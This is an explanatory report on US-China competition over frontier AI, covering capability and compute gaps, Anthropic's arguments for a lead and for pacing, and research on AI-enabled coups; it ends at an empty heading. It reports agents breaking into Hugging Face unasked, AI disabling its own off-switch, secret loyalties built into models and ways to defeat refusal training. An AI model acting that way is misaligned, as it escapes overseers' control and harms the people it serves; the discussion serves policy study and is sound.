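# Geopolitical competition over AI, and whether any state can be trusted with the most capable systems

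## What frontier AI is, who leads, and what the dispute is about

The United States and China are competing to build and use the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and companies in the two countries make most of them. In 2024 the United States produced forty notable models, China fifteen and Europe three, according to Segal's essay *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. Politicians, AI companies and researchers disagree about whether one of these countries can be trusted with such systems more than the other, whether any state can be trusted with them, and whether the competition itself is the main danger.

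Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, so the list changes every few months. In late 2026 it includes OpenAI's GPT-6 models and Anthropic's Claude Fable models, both from American companies. Unlike systems that do one job, such as recognising faces, a single frontier model can write software, answer medical questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

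Each model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. Training requires compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold every year since 2010, and the largest machines now hold more than 100,000 AI chips and draw as much power as a medium-sized city. Running a trained model for users also takes compute, so a country short of chips has trouble both training strong models and serving them to many people.

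Most American developers keep the weights of their best models on their own servers. Most of the best-known Chinese models are open-weight, meaning that their developers publish the weights, although some Chinese companies have begun to keep their strongest models private. Anyone can run an open-weight model privately and adapt it, and nobody can take it away from them. This also means that the developer cannot monitor misuse and that users can remove the model's safeguards.

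### Why governments treat AI as national power

A model that does ordinary office work can also do work that matters to armies and spies. The clearest example in 2026 was the search for software flaws. Banks, hospitals and power grids run on software with unnoticed flaws, some of which would let an intruder in. Whoever finds such a flaw first can fix it or use it to break in.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find software security flaws on its own and combine several into an attack. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, reports that the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. The company argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.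 Officials in Beijing, in turn, worry about American models. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reported that in September China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of how AI makes it easier to find vulnerabilities and turn them into weapons.

Armed forces already use these systems. Anthropic wrote that China's military buys commercial models, including DeepSeek's, to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. According to Segal, Claude supported American military operations in Iran. Some people expect AI to become superintelligent, meaning that it would surpass humans at nearly all intellectual work. Segal wrote that this could happen within three to five years if models keep improving with scale as many laboratory leaders expect, but that other researchers are more sceptical.

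Companies, not governments, build most of this technology. The US government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, Segal noted, while American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. A state that wants frontier AI depends on companies that understand the technology better than its regulators do.

### The gap in models

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with SpaceX's AI division and Meta close behind. Leading Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Alibaba.

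Researchers usually measure the gap between the two groups in months. They test a Chinese model, find the earlier American model that scored about the same, and count the time between the two releases. The estimates below come from four sources. Two are Epoch AI, an independent research group, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre. The third is the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which published its figures in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The last row is an internal estimate by DeepSeek researchers, which Parekh (2026) relayed from the news site The Information in *AI: China’s Growing US Tech Eclipse*.

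| Estimate | What it covers | Chinese lag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch AI | General ability, from 2023 to at least December 2025 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | General ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI | Hacking skill of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| DeepSeek researchers | Best American and Chinese models, October 2026 | About 3 to 6 months |

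AISI compared open-weight models with closed ones, not China with America, but both open models it tested are Chinese. It treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare with the best closed systems before similar abilities become available to everyone without safeguards.

A single score does not show how much a model's ability varies between skills. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, beat the best American models in one evaluator's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a harder test by government evaluators, in which models had to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into working attacks. Kimi K3 never reached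 the most serious outcome, the power to run any code on the target, while the most capable models reached it in 20 cases on average. By mid-September, after a round of American releases, Kimi K3 had dropped to ninth in the Artificial Analysis ranking.

Percentages can also mislead. Stanford University's annual AI Index put the performance gap at 2.7%, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but that is a difference in scores and can coexist with a lag of several months.

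The measurements also disagree on the trend. According to The Decoder, CAISI's data show the gap widening, while the Artificial Analysis index shows it roughly constant, and AISI found it narrowing for hacking. All three findings predate the events of November 2026. That month, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.ai missed the planned release of its next flagship model, and Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power. The DeepSeek researchers thought the lag could reach nine months if American companies fully blocked distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

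All of this concerns models that outsiders can test, and companies on both sides have others. China probably trails by three to nine months overall and by longer in some dangerous capabilities, and the gap may soon grow.

### The gap in compute

The American lead is far larger in compute. Anthropic's paper cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as the American company Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis by McGuire for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives the same figures. McGuire took the performance of each planned chip from the two companies' public roadmaps and multiplied it by the number of chips each company might make.

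The 4% figure is a generous estimate. It assumes that Huawei makes two million chips in 2026, about 30% of Nvidia's 6.75 million, and each Huawei chip is much weaker. If Huawei makes one million chips, which McGuire treats as the middle case, its share is under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

McGuire and Anthropic both favour tight limits on chip sales to China, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories, but other estimates are similar. The research summaries in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* put Huawei below 4% of Nvidia in 2026, and at perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank whose figures appear in testimony published by the Hudson Institute, put Huawei's output at 1% to 2% of total US output, which is larger than Nvidia's alone.

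Chinese developers also run many Nvidia chips, however, so one company's yearly output is a poor guide to the compute they can use. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute delivered since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of seven to one rather than twenty-five to one. Smugglers had supplied perhaps a third of China's total by the end of 2025, but the estimate is very uncertain, ranging from the equivalent of 290,000 Nvidia H100s to 1.6 million.

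Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Nvidia processors in data centres outside China were vital to training Kimi K3, according to the report that Parekh relayed. Since 19 November 2026, a US rule has required licences for much of this renting.

Explanations differ for how Chinese developers stay within months of the leaders with so much less compute. Anthropic credits Chinese talent, but also gaps in the export controls and large-scale distillation of American models. McGuire gives China more credit, judging it equal or superior to the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and behind only in chips. If Anthropic is right, closing the gaps in the controls and stopping the distillation should widen the American lead in models considerably. The November delays fit that view, but they are only a few weeks of evidence.

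### Where China may be ahead

A country gains little from having the best model if nobody there uses it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* divides the race into compute, models and applications, and expects China to do best in applications because it is strong in advanced manufacturing. On this view, Beijing can accept somewhat weaker models for a decade if it builds them into factories, robots and drones faster than America does. Anthropic has also warned in a paper that faster adoption at home and cheap exports could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models.

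China's lead in robots and manufacturing is well supported. It may also lead in AI adoption generally, but nobody has shown this. The Next Web, citing the Stanford index, reported that China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and accounts for 69.7% of the world's AI patent filings. However, industrial robots do not necessarily run frontier models, and patents do not always lead to products. Evidence on the use of AI itself is mixed. Parekh noted that Chinese models led in the volume of text processed this year through OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. But according to Anthropic, large companies have been slower to adopt Chinese open-weight models than closed frontier ones, and Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

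### Three terms

Loss of control means that AI systems act against the intentions of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop or correct them, for example because a system has disabled its own off-switch. This differs from misuse, such as a government using an obedient AI system to track dissidents.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on every other power. Having the best model for a few months is not enough. The usual worry is that AI will speed up AI research, so that a small lead grows until no rival can close it.

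In a security dilemma, one state's defensive measures look threatening to another, which arms in response, even if neither wants a conflict. AI that finds software flaws fits this pattern closely because a rival cannot easily tell whether the AI's owner means to repair the flaws or exploit them.

### The positions and the questions between them

Three positions dominate the debate:

- Democracies must stay ahead, because China's ruling party would use the most capable AI to entrench repression at home and extend its power abroad.
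- No state can be trusted with frontier AI, because every major power, the United States included, would be dangerous with it.
- The race is the greater danger, because it pushes all sides towards loss of control or war, which would be worse than either country's winning.

People who want democracies to stay ahead are claiming that some states would be safer holders of frontier AI than others. This is compatible with the view that no state can be trusted with it, since the safer of two countries may still not be safe enough.

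Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- Would a lead in AI let one state dominate the others? Anthropic expects a new capability to reach the battlefield within weeks, whereas The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, reported that armed forces need years to absorb AI.
- How do governments already use AI on their own populations, and what restrains them?
- How have the major powers treated other countries when they had the upper hand?
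- Which country is more likely to keep advanced AI under control?
- Does rivalry lead developers to neglect safety, and if so, would a long American lead ease the pressure or add to it?
- Could rival states check that the others were keeping to an agreed limit?

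## The case that democracies must stay ahead of China

The argument that democracies must stay ahead of China took its present form in two essays from 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and would give its owner a decisive military advantage. He wanted the United States to have a comfortable lead over China, partly so that it could proceed with some caution. Later that year Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed in *Machines of Loving Grace* that democracies form a coalition, control the supply of advanced chips, and offer other countries a share of AI's benefits in return for their support.

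Anthropic has kept this position. After the Paris AI summit in February 2025, it wrote that the need for democracies to keep the lead should be central to the next summit. The May 2026 paper *2028* states the company's position most fully, and Amodei has since written three essays that extend or qualify it. The Trump administration and some members of Congress make the same case more bluntly.

### The argument step by step

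The argument starts from military and economic power. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagined a country with 100 million AI "geniuses" that could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research and other tasks. A rival three years behind, he suggested, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Anthropic adds that strong models would speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would extend to other military technologies. The comparison with swordsmen is only an illustration, and no war has yet tested it.

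Leadership would also bring influence over how everyone else uses the technology. Anthropic argues that the political system in which the best AI is built will shape the rules for developing and using it. A country that runs its economy on foreign models and data centres gives the country supplying them some influence over it. For this reason Anthropic dislikes the word "race", which suggests a finish line. The company instead describes a continuing contest over the capability of models, their adoption at home, their sale abroad, and each country's political stability while AI changes its economy. It considers capability the most important of these.

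Anthropic notes that the Chinese Communist Party controls the world's largest authoritarian state and the only well-funded laboratories outside the United States that are close to the frontier. In Xinjiang, where most of China's Uyghurs live, state security agencies have combined facial recognition, biometric records and communications monitoring in a surveillance system. Frontier AI would make such a system cheaper and more thorough, in part because the state would need fewer people to run it. China has also exported these tools, and other autocrats have used them to stifle dissent. Anthropic expects the Party to use AI for hacking abroad and for what Chinese strategists call "intelligentization", which means rebuilding the armed forces around AI to overtake the American military.

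Elected governments, by contrast, answer to voters and courts. Anthropic's paper says little about this claim, although the whole comparison depends on it. Amodei's June essay lists American limits on state power, including the First, Fourth and Fifth Amendments and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for domestic law enforcement. Amodei thinks modern democracies have mostly balanced the state's power against its citizens' liberty, though uneasily.

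If all of this is right, the world would be safer with the United States ahead than with China ahead. But two equal powers might hold each other in check, so to show that democracies need a large lead and not just parity, Anthropic also has to show that a close contest is dangerous in itself.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic chose 2028 because it expects AI to be transforming economies and armed forces by then. Its two scenarios depend on what American policymakers do now. In one, they tighten the limits on China's access to chips and American models. In the other, they loosen those limits or leave the gaps in them open.

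| | Democracies far ahead | China neck and neck |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | American models lead by 12 to 24 months, and the lead is growing | Chinese models are only a few months behind |
| Compute | The gap widens, and enforcement frustrates smuggling and the use of chips abroad | Chinese companies still get American chips through licences, smuggling and foreign data centres |
| Adoption | American AI spreads quickly through industry, health care and science | China puts slightly weaker models to work faster, in its economy and its armed forces |
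| Hacking | Defenders use AI to close off Chinese access to their networks | Chinese military hackers gain more access to infrastructure in most countries |
| World market | Chinese AI companies compete only within a narrow group of autocracies | Cheap Chinese models and data centres spread, especially in poorer countries |

With a lead of 12 to 24 months, an ability that American companies released in 2028 would reach China in 2029 or 2030, and democracies could use that time to secure their networks and settle international rules. The lead in late 2026 is probably three to nine months, so Anthropic is asking for a much larger one. It thinks this may be possible if Washington stops chip smuggling, the use of restricted chips in foreign data centres, and distillation, but it gives no calculation to support the figure of 12 to 24 months.

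The second scenario looks a lot like 2026 continued for two more years, with more powerful models on both sides. The resemblance makes it plausible, but a reader who finds the present tolerable needs a further reason to fear it.

Both scenarios leave out important possibilities, such as an American company losing control of its own AI or Beijing lashing out as it falls behind. Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) argued that China could instead act before the advantage became permanent.

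### Why a large lead might make AI safer

Anthropic prefers a large lead to a small one mainly for safety reasons. It argues that if Chinese models are level with American ones or just behind, companies in both countries will feel pressure to release products before testing them properly, and governments will hesitate to regulate for fear of slowing their own side down. Anthropic also points to weaker safety testing at Chinese laboratories, which implies that careful developers would be competing with less careful ones.

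A lead could give developers time to investigate problems with their models. Suppose American companies are 18 months ahead of Chinese companies, and a new American model behaves in ways its developers do not understand. They could spend six months investigating and still be a year ahead. If their lead were only three months, the same investigation would put them three months behind.

A national lead over China can give American companies room to be careful, but somebody still has to make them use it. These companies also compete with each other, and that lead does not make Anthropic any less worried about OpenAI. Amodei accepts that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom on safety.

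### Slowing down by as much as the lead allows

In September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow how fast they improve their models (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Two developments had changed his mind. AI had begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And that summer, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

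The proposal is called pacing, which means deliberately slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Companies would go on training models, but they would take longer to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators roughly the access that its own employees have. The evaluators check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
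2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult without government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying.

China limits how far the second step can go. According to Bauschard, Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed by more, those projects would pull ahead and take the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Even if nothing went wrong, China could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

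The size of the lead therefore limits how long democracies can slow down, and the lead is currently small. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A lead of three to nine months is too short to allow that delay, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough. This is why limits on China's chips and a slowdown at home fit together in his thinking, even though one sounds hawkish and the other cautious.

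At the end of November, Amodei (2026) made the plan more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to help build later ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself.

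Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated the effect of such a wait in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The group's model suggests that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. These are medians from very wide ranges, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. If the estimates are roughly right, the United States' present lead is probably large enough to absorb the delay, but the speed limit would gain far less than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

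Lifland thinks no realistic lead over China is long enough to make the risk very small, because that would take many years of slower progress. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to get an international agreement. He would resume only if Beijing seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought measures the lead in compute instead of months and reaches a more comfortable answer. Parrack puts the American advantage in AI compute at about nine to one, while Epoch AI puts it at seven to one. A leading American laboratory may have 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. Research speed doesn't rise in proportion to compute, so the American laboratory's research might be 1.9 times as fast once the two had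 equally good models. The United States could then use some of its lead for safety and still match China's pace with a fraction of its own compute. Even if the two countries' models were equally good, the United States could run about nine times as many copies.

Parrack also doubts that developing AI at full speed saves as much time as it seems to. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A lead is also of little use if China can steal the model's weights, so time spent on security helps protect it. This is a good argument for modest pacing, but it depends on the chip controls continuing to work and on the United States being able to use its compute as effectively as China, which could pool its resources.

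According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei's answer to people who worry about China is that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways of holding China back. He supports three bills on chips for that purpose.

### Bargaining from a lead

Anthropic says that it wants to talk to Chinese experts about AI safety, and that such talks are most likely to succeed when the United States has a large advantage. A country that is far ahead has more it can offer or withhold. In the first 2028 scenario, Washington uses its position to encourage Beijing to cooperate on AI governance and trade. In September, *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that if the United States is thinking about slowing down, it must get serious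 about ensuring that China holds back too.

Amodei's June essay describes how the bargaining might work on a larger scale. Democracies would share chips, chipmaking machines and AI-based defences with one another, and deny the chips and machines to adversaries. Other countries could join if they accepted the coalition's standards, including a ban on AI-powered repression. Ideally, the whole world would eventually join. *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, published by The Decoder, describes the plan as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

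But a large lead may also make Beijing less willing to sign a pacing deal. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argued that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that Washington will need threats to get a mutual one. In Anthropic's first scenario, the US lead is still growing in 2028. If Salib is right, the United States would have to give up part of that lead to get an agreement, and Anthropic has not said how much it would give up. The two governments have not settled this, but they have made a small start. In November, Amodei welcomed White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

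### Washington's version

American officials agree with Amodei about the danger of a Chinese lead, but they have been much less interested in slowing down. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in June that China getting ahead was the biggest risk from AI, as Seth reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (2026). In September he went further, saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that President Trump has issued similar warnings, mostly against people who want to restrict data centres or slow AI development.

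Members of Congress have voiced similar concerns. *US officials fear 'supervillain' China pulling ahead in AI race* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks are worried about China eroding America's lead. The headline's comparison, with the United States as the superhero, gives a fair idea of the tone. Anthropic, by contrast, also asks what a country should do with a lead.

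Some supporters of the administration's view think any slowdown is reckless. Thiessen (2026), in *The AI danger that matters most?*, quoted Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, who argued that the United States could close a gap in nuclear missiles during the Cold War by building more of them. With AI, Brose said, the leader's advantage compounds, and a country that falls behind may never catch up. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, attacked the pacing plan on similar grounds.

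Brose's argument is serious, and Amodei accepts much of its premise. It shows that losing the lead would be disastrous, but it doesn't show that a delay of a few months would lose it. China would have to overtake the United States, which has several times its compute. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argued that people who expect pacing AI development to let China win misread China's capabilities. The title refers to the late 1950s, when many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had far more long-range missiles than the United States.

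By October Bessent had moderated his tone. He still criticised "alarmism", but he conceded that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable, according to International Business Times' *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (2026). That brought him closer to Amodei's position, although he did not adopt the pacing plan.

### Who stands to gain

Several of the people who make this case would profit if governments acted on it. Anthropic's three policy requests would all help its business. Restricting China's access to chips would weaken Anthropic's competitors there, action against distillation would make it harder for others to copy its models cheaply, and government support for exports would bring it customers. The company filed draft paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, the same month Amodei published his essay on policy. Anduril sells autonomous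 weapons, and Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that bets on AI.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) applies this criticism to pacing itself. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions, since Amodei is not worried enough to delay the listing. In Karpf's view, each proposal benefits Anthropic, which would like the government to make its competitors adopt practices Anthropic already follows. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent without government enforcement, because they would be working beside much better paid colleagues whose jobs they might want.

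Some evidence suggests that Anthropic is not acting only out of self-interest. A waiting period delays Anthropic while it is ahead. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness, and American states to be free to pass stricter laws than Congress does. A company that cared only about its profits would probably not ask for either. People who want looser limits have interests too. Parekh noted that Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips in question, has opposed Amodei on China all year.

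The argument may be right despite Anthropic's commercial interest in it, but that interest is a reason to look for independent support where Anthropic is the main source, for example on how much of China's progress comes from distillation or whether a two-year lead is achievable.

### The danger from democratic governments and AI companies

Critics often object that this position trusts the US government too much. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for warning that AI will bring almost unimaginable power while his company, partly because of his fear of China, helps the United States to acquire it.

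Amodei does not claim that the American government is safe with powerful AI. He wrote in June that existing legal and constitutional protections are not fully equipped for a sudden seizure of power with AI. An automated drone army might obey an unlawful order that human soldiers might refuse. An AI system could also work out the most private details of every citizen's life from information that is already widely available, and American civil liberties law was not written with this ability in mind.

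He proposed several new limits on the state:

- Autonomous weapons should respond to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders, possibly through an off-switch that judges control.
- Governments should not use fully autonomous weapons at home at all.
- Congress should stop agencies from buying Americans' personal data from private companies for bulk analysis.
- Anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's own.

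Amodei also worries about companies, including his own. He compared them to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state, and wrote that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. Anthropic has a trust meant to hold the company to its mission, and Amodei thinks the industry needs to go further.

This is a reasonable reply to the charge of naivety, but it makes the argument for an American lead more conditional than *2028* suggests. Neither of that paper's scenarios includes a democratic government that uses AI against its own citizens. Amodei wants democracies to extend their lead now, but the new limits he wants on how they use it were only proposals when he wrote. If the lead grows before those limits are adopted, the United States will hold it under laws he considers inadequate.

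## The case that no state can be trusted with frontier AI

People who say no state can be trusted with frontier AI sometimes mean that all the major powers are about equally dangerous, and sometimes that none of them is safe enough. These are separate claims that support different policies.

### Ranking claims and threshold claims

A ranking claim is that one state would be a safer holder of frontier AI than another, or that there is little difference between them. A threshold claim is that a state is, or is not, safe enough to hold frontier AI at all.

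Suppose countries A and B could each use AI to gain decisive power over everyone else. There is a 20% chance that A would abuse that power and a 40% chance that B would, so B is twice as dangerous. But if the world should accept a risk of at most 1%, both countries are too dangerous, since even A's risk is twenty times that limit.

If each country is equally likely to get there first, the overall chance of abuse is 30%. A policy that raised A's chance of winning to 90% would reduce this to 22%. Even if A were certain to win, the risk would still be 20%. Getting below that requires making A itself safer, for example through laws that limit what its leaders can do with AI. If those laws cut the chance that A abuses AI after winning to 5%, and A still had a 90% chance of winning, the overall risk would fall to 8.5%.

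Other numbers would support other policies:

| Chance of abuse by A and by B | What follows if the limit is 1% |
| --- | --- |
| 20% and 40% | It is better for A to lead, but A needs new restraints before it gains decisive power |
| 30% and 30% | It does not matter who leads, so only restraints reduce the risk |
| 0.5% and 40% | Keeping A ahead solves most of the problem |
| 0.5% and 0.5% | Neither country's lead is a reason for alarm |

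Amodei's position fits the first row, and Treasury Secretary Bessent's is closer to the third.

Nobody can measure these probabilities, and the 1% limit is a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Still, showing that a country fails the limit takes less evidence than showing that two countries are equally dangerous. The first requires showing only that the chance of abuse is more than very small, while the second requires estimating the danger from each country and finding that the estimates match.

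### Power without helpers

Every ruler in history has needed other people, such as soldiers to fight, police to make arrests and officials to carry out orders, and any of them could refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for Forethought, argues that this need spreads power through society, even under a dictatorship, and that advanced AI could remove that need.

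Some who make this case cite the Saturday Night Massacre of October 1973. President Richard Nixon ordered the attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general resigned instead, and his deputy also refused and left. The next official in line carried out the order, but the refusals caused a public outcry, and Nixon resigned within a year. An AI system trained to obey the president would have carried out the order immediately, with no resignations to cause an outcry.

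In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei wrote that today's autocracies can be only as repressive as the people carrying out their orders will allow, and that powerful AI would remove this limit. He saw a similar problem in democracies, where a government might get around the usual safeguards because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

The restraints on an elected leader depend on people too. A court's ruling that an order is illegal has an effect only if officials and soldiers obey the court. If AI systems do the work of those officials and soldiers and put the president's instructions first, the president can ignore the ruling. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who orders the deployment of such systems throughout the executive branch, with only minimal checks that they comply with the law. The press objects and some officials resign, but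 the president goes ahead, and judges allow it under pressure.

Governments also pass the AI systems they acquire on to their successors, so a country that trusts its current president with an AI-run police force has to trust every later president with it. If one leader in twenty would abuse such a force, the chance that at least one of the next ten would do so is about 40%. Elections limit the damage by removing bad leaders after a few years, but only if those leaders cannot use the system to stay in office.

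This argument depends on AI replacing people, not just helping them. A police force with AI analysts and human officers can still refuse to make arrests. Davidson and colleagues expect automation to come gradually, but they think military competition will push armies towards it, and a coup does not require a fully automated army. Sixty soldiers overthrew the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Groups this small can succeed if they keep other forces from stepping in.

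### How AI could enable a coup

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, though they were rare in mature democracies. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could make coups more likely everywhere.

AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. For example, an army might buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state, without clear instructions on which comes first when they conflict. The army could do this without anyone planning to misuse the robots. The head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so asking for obedient robots looks legitimate, and tension with a rival power gives the army a reason to hurry. Years later, the same robots might follow an illegal order from the head of state.

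AI systems could also have secret loyalties, appearing to serve everyone while advancing one person's interests. The chief executive of an AI company could order its AI systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to the generation after that. Eventually the army might buy a descendant of these models. Testing could miss the loyalty, especially if the company's AI were much better than the auditors'. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment by Marks and colleagues, who gave a model a hidden objective and asked other teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only query the model failed. Auditors can therefore detect hidden objectives, at least today's fairly crude ones, but they need a lot of access.

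Even without loyal robots, a few people could gain exclusive access to the most capable models. Davidson estimated a 40% chance that better software alone would produce about three years' worth of progress in the first four months after AI takes over all AI research. A project with a four-month lead might then be as far ahead of its rivals as ChatGPT was ahead of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. The people in charge could use their models for hacking, weapons design and political strategy before anyone else had anything comparable. If they had also replaced their human researchers with AI, very few people would know about this.

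One of the report's scenarios shows how these dangers could combine. The US government moves all frontier AI development into a single project for national security, and appoints a scientist to run it. The scientist gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He comes to fear that the Pentagon will turn the technology into a weapon, so he has his systems build loyalty to himself into every later model, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, combat robots surround the White House.

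In this story, trusting "America" with AI means trusting whoever ends up controlling America's AI. The scientist did not take the job to seize power, and he could have told himself that he was preventing a war.

A leader could also dismantle checks and balances from within the political system, as has happened without AI in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a leader enforce minor laws against every political opponent. Taxes on AI companies could make a government less dependent on its citizens, much as oil revenue has done in some countries.

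Davidson and colleagues describe how a coup could happen, but they make no claim about how likely one is or how many leaders would try. They assume AI far more capable than the models of April 2025, able to outperform top human experts in weapons development, strategy and hacking. Models have since moved closer to that level, most clearly in hacking. Their report supports the threshold claim because even a modest chance of a coup would exceed a limit of 1%. But they believe that countermeasures, such as audits and shared control of military AI, could reduce the danger to a very low level. If they are right, a state could become safe enough, even though none is now.

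### Could AI systems refuse?

Developers could also train AI systems to refuse improper orders, and Anthropic is trying to do this. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that the company wants from its Claude models. Askell and colleagues compare Claude to a soldier who might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, and want it to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, calls the document's treatment of conscientious objection its most striking feature.

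Training models to refuse terrible orders, if it worked, could be a better check than relying on human soldiers, who sometimes obey them. Every copy of a well-trained model might refuse. But because the copies are alike, a trick that makes one obey will probably work on the others.

A determined leader could get around a model's safety training in several ways. Anyone who controls a model's weights can retrain it, and AI companies already keep versions without most of the safety training for research. A leader could also lie to the model about recent events, since it usually has less information about its situation than a human officer would. Or the leader could use another AI system to search for legal arguments that would get the model to comply.

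Armed forces may not want machines that question their orders, either. When Davidson and colleagues wrote, military AI systems followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. A robot that overrules its commander could prevent a coup, but if it misjudged the law, humans would have lost control of it. Training AI to refuse unlawful orders is worth doing, but it protects citizens only if their leaders cannot undo that training.

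### Why good intentions may not be enough

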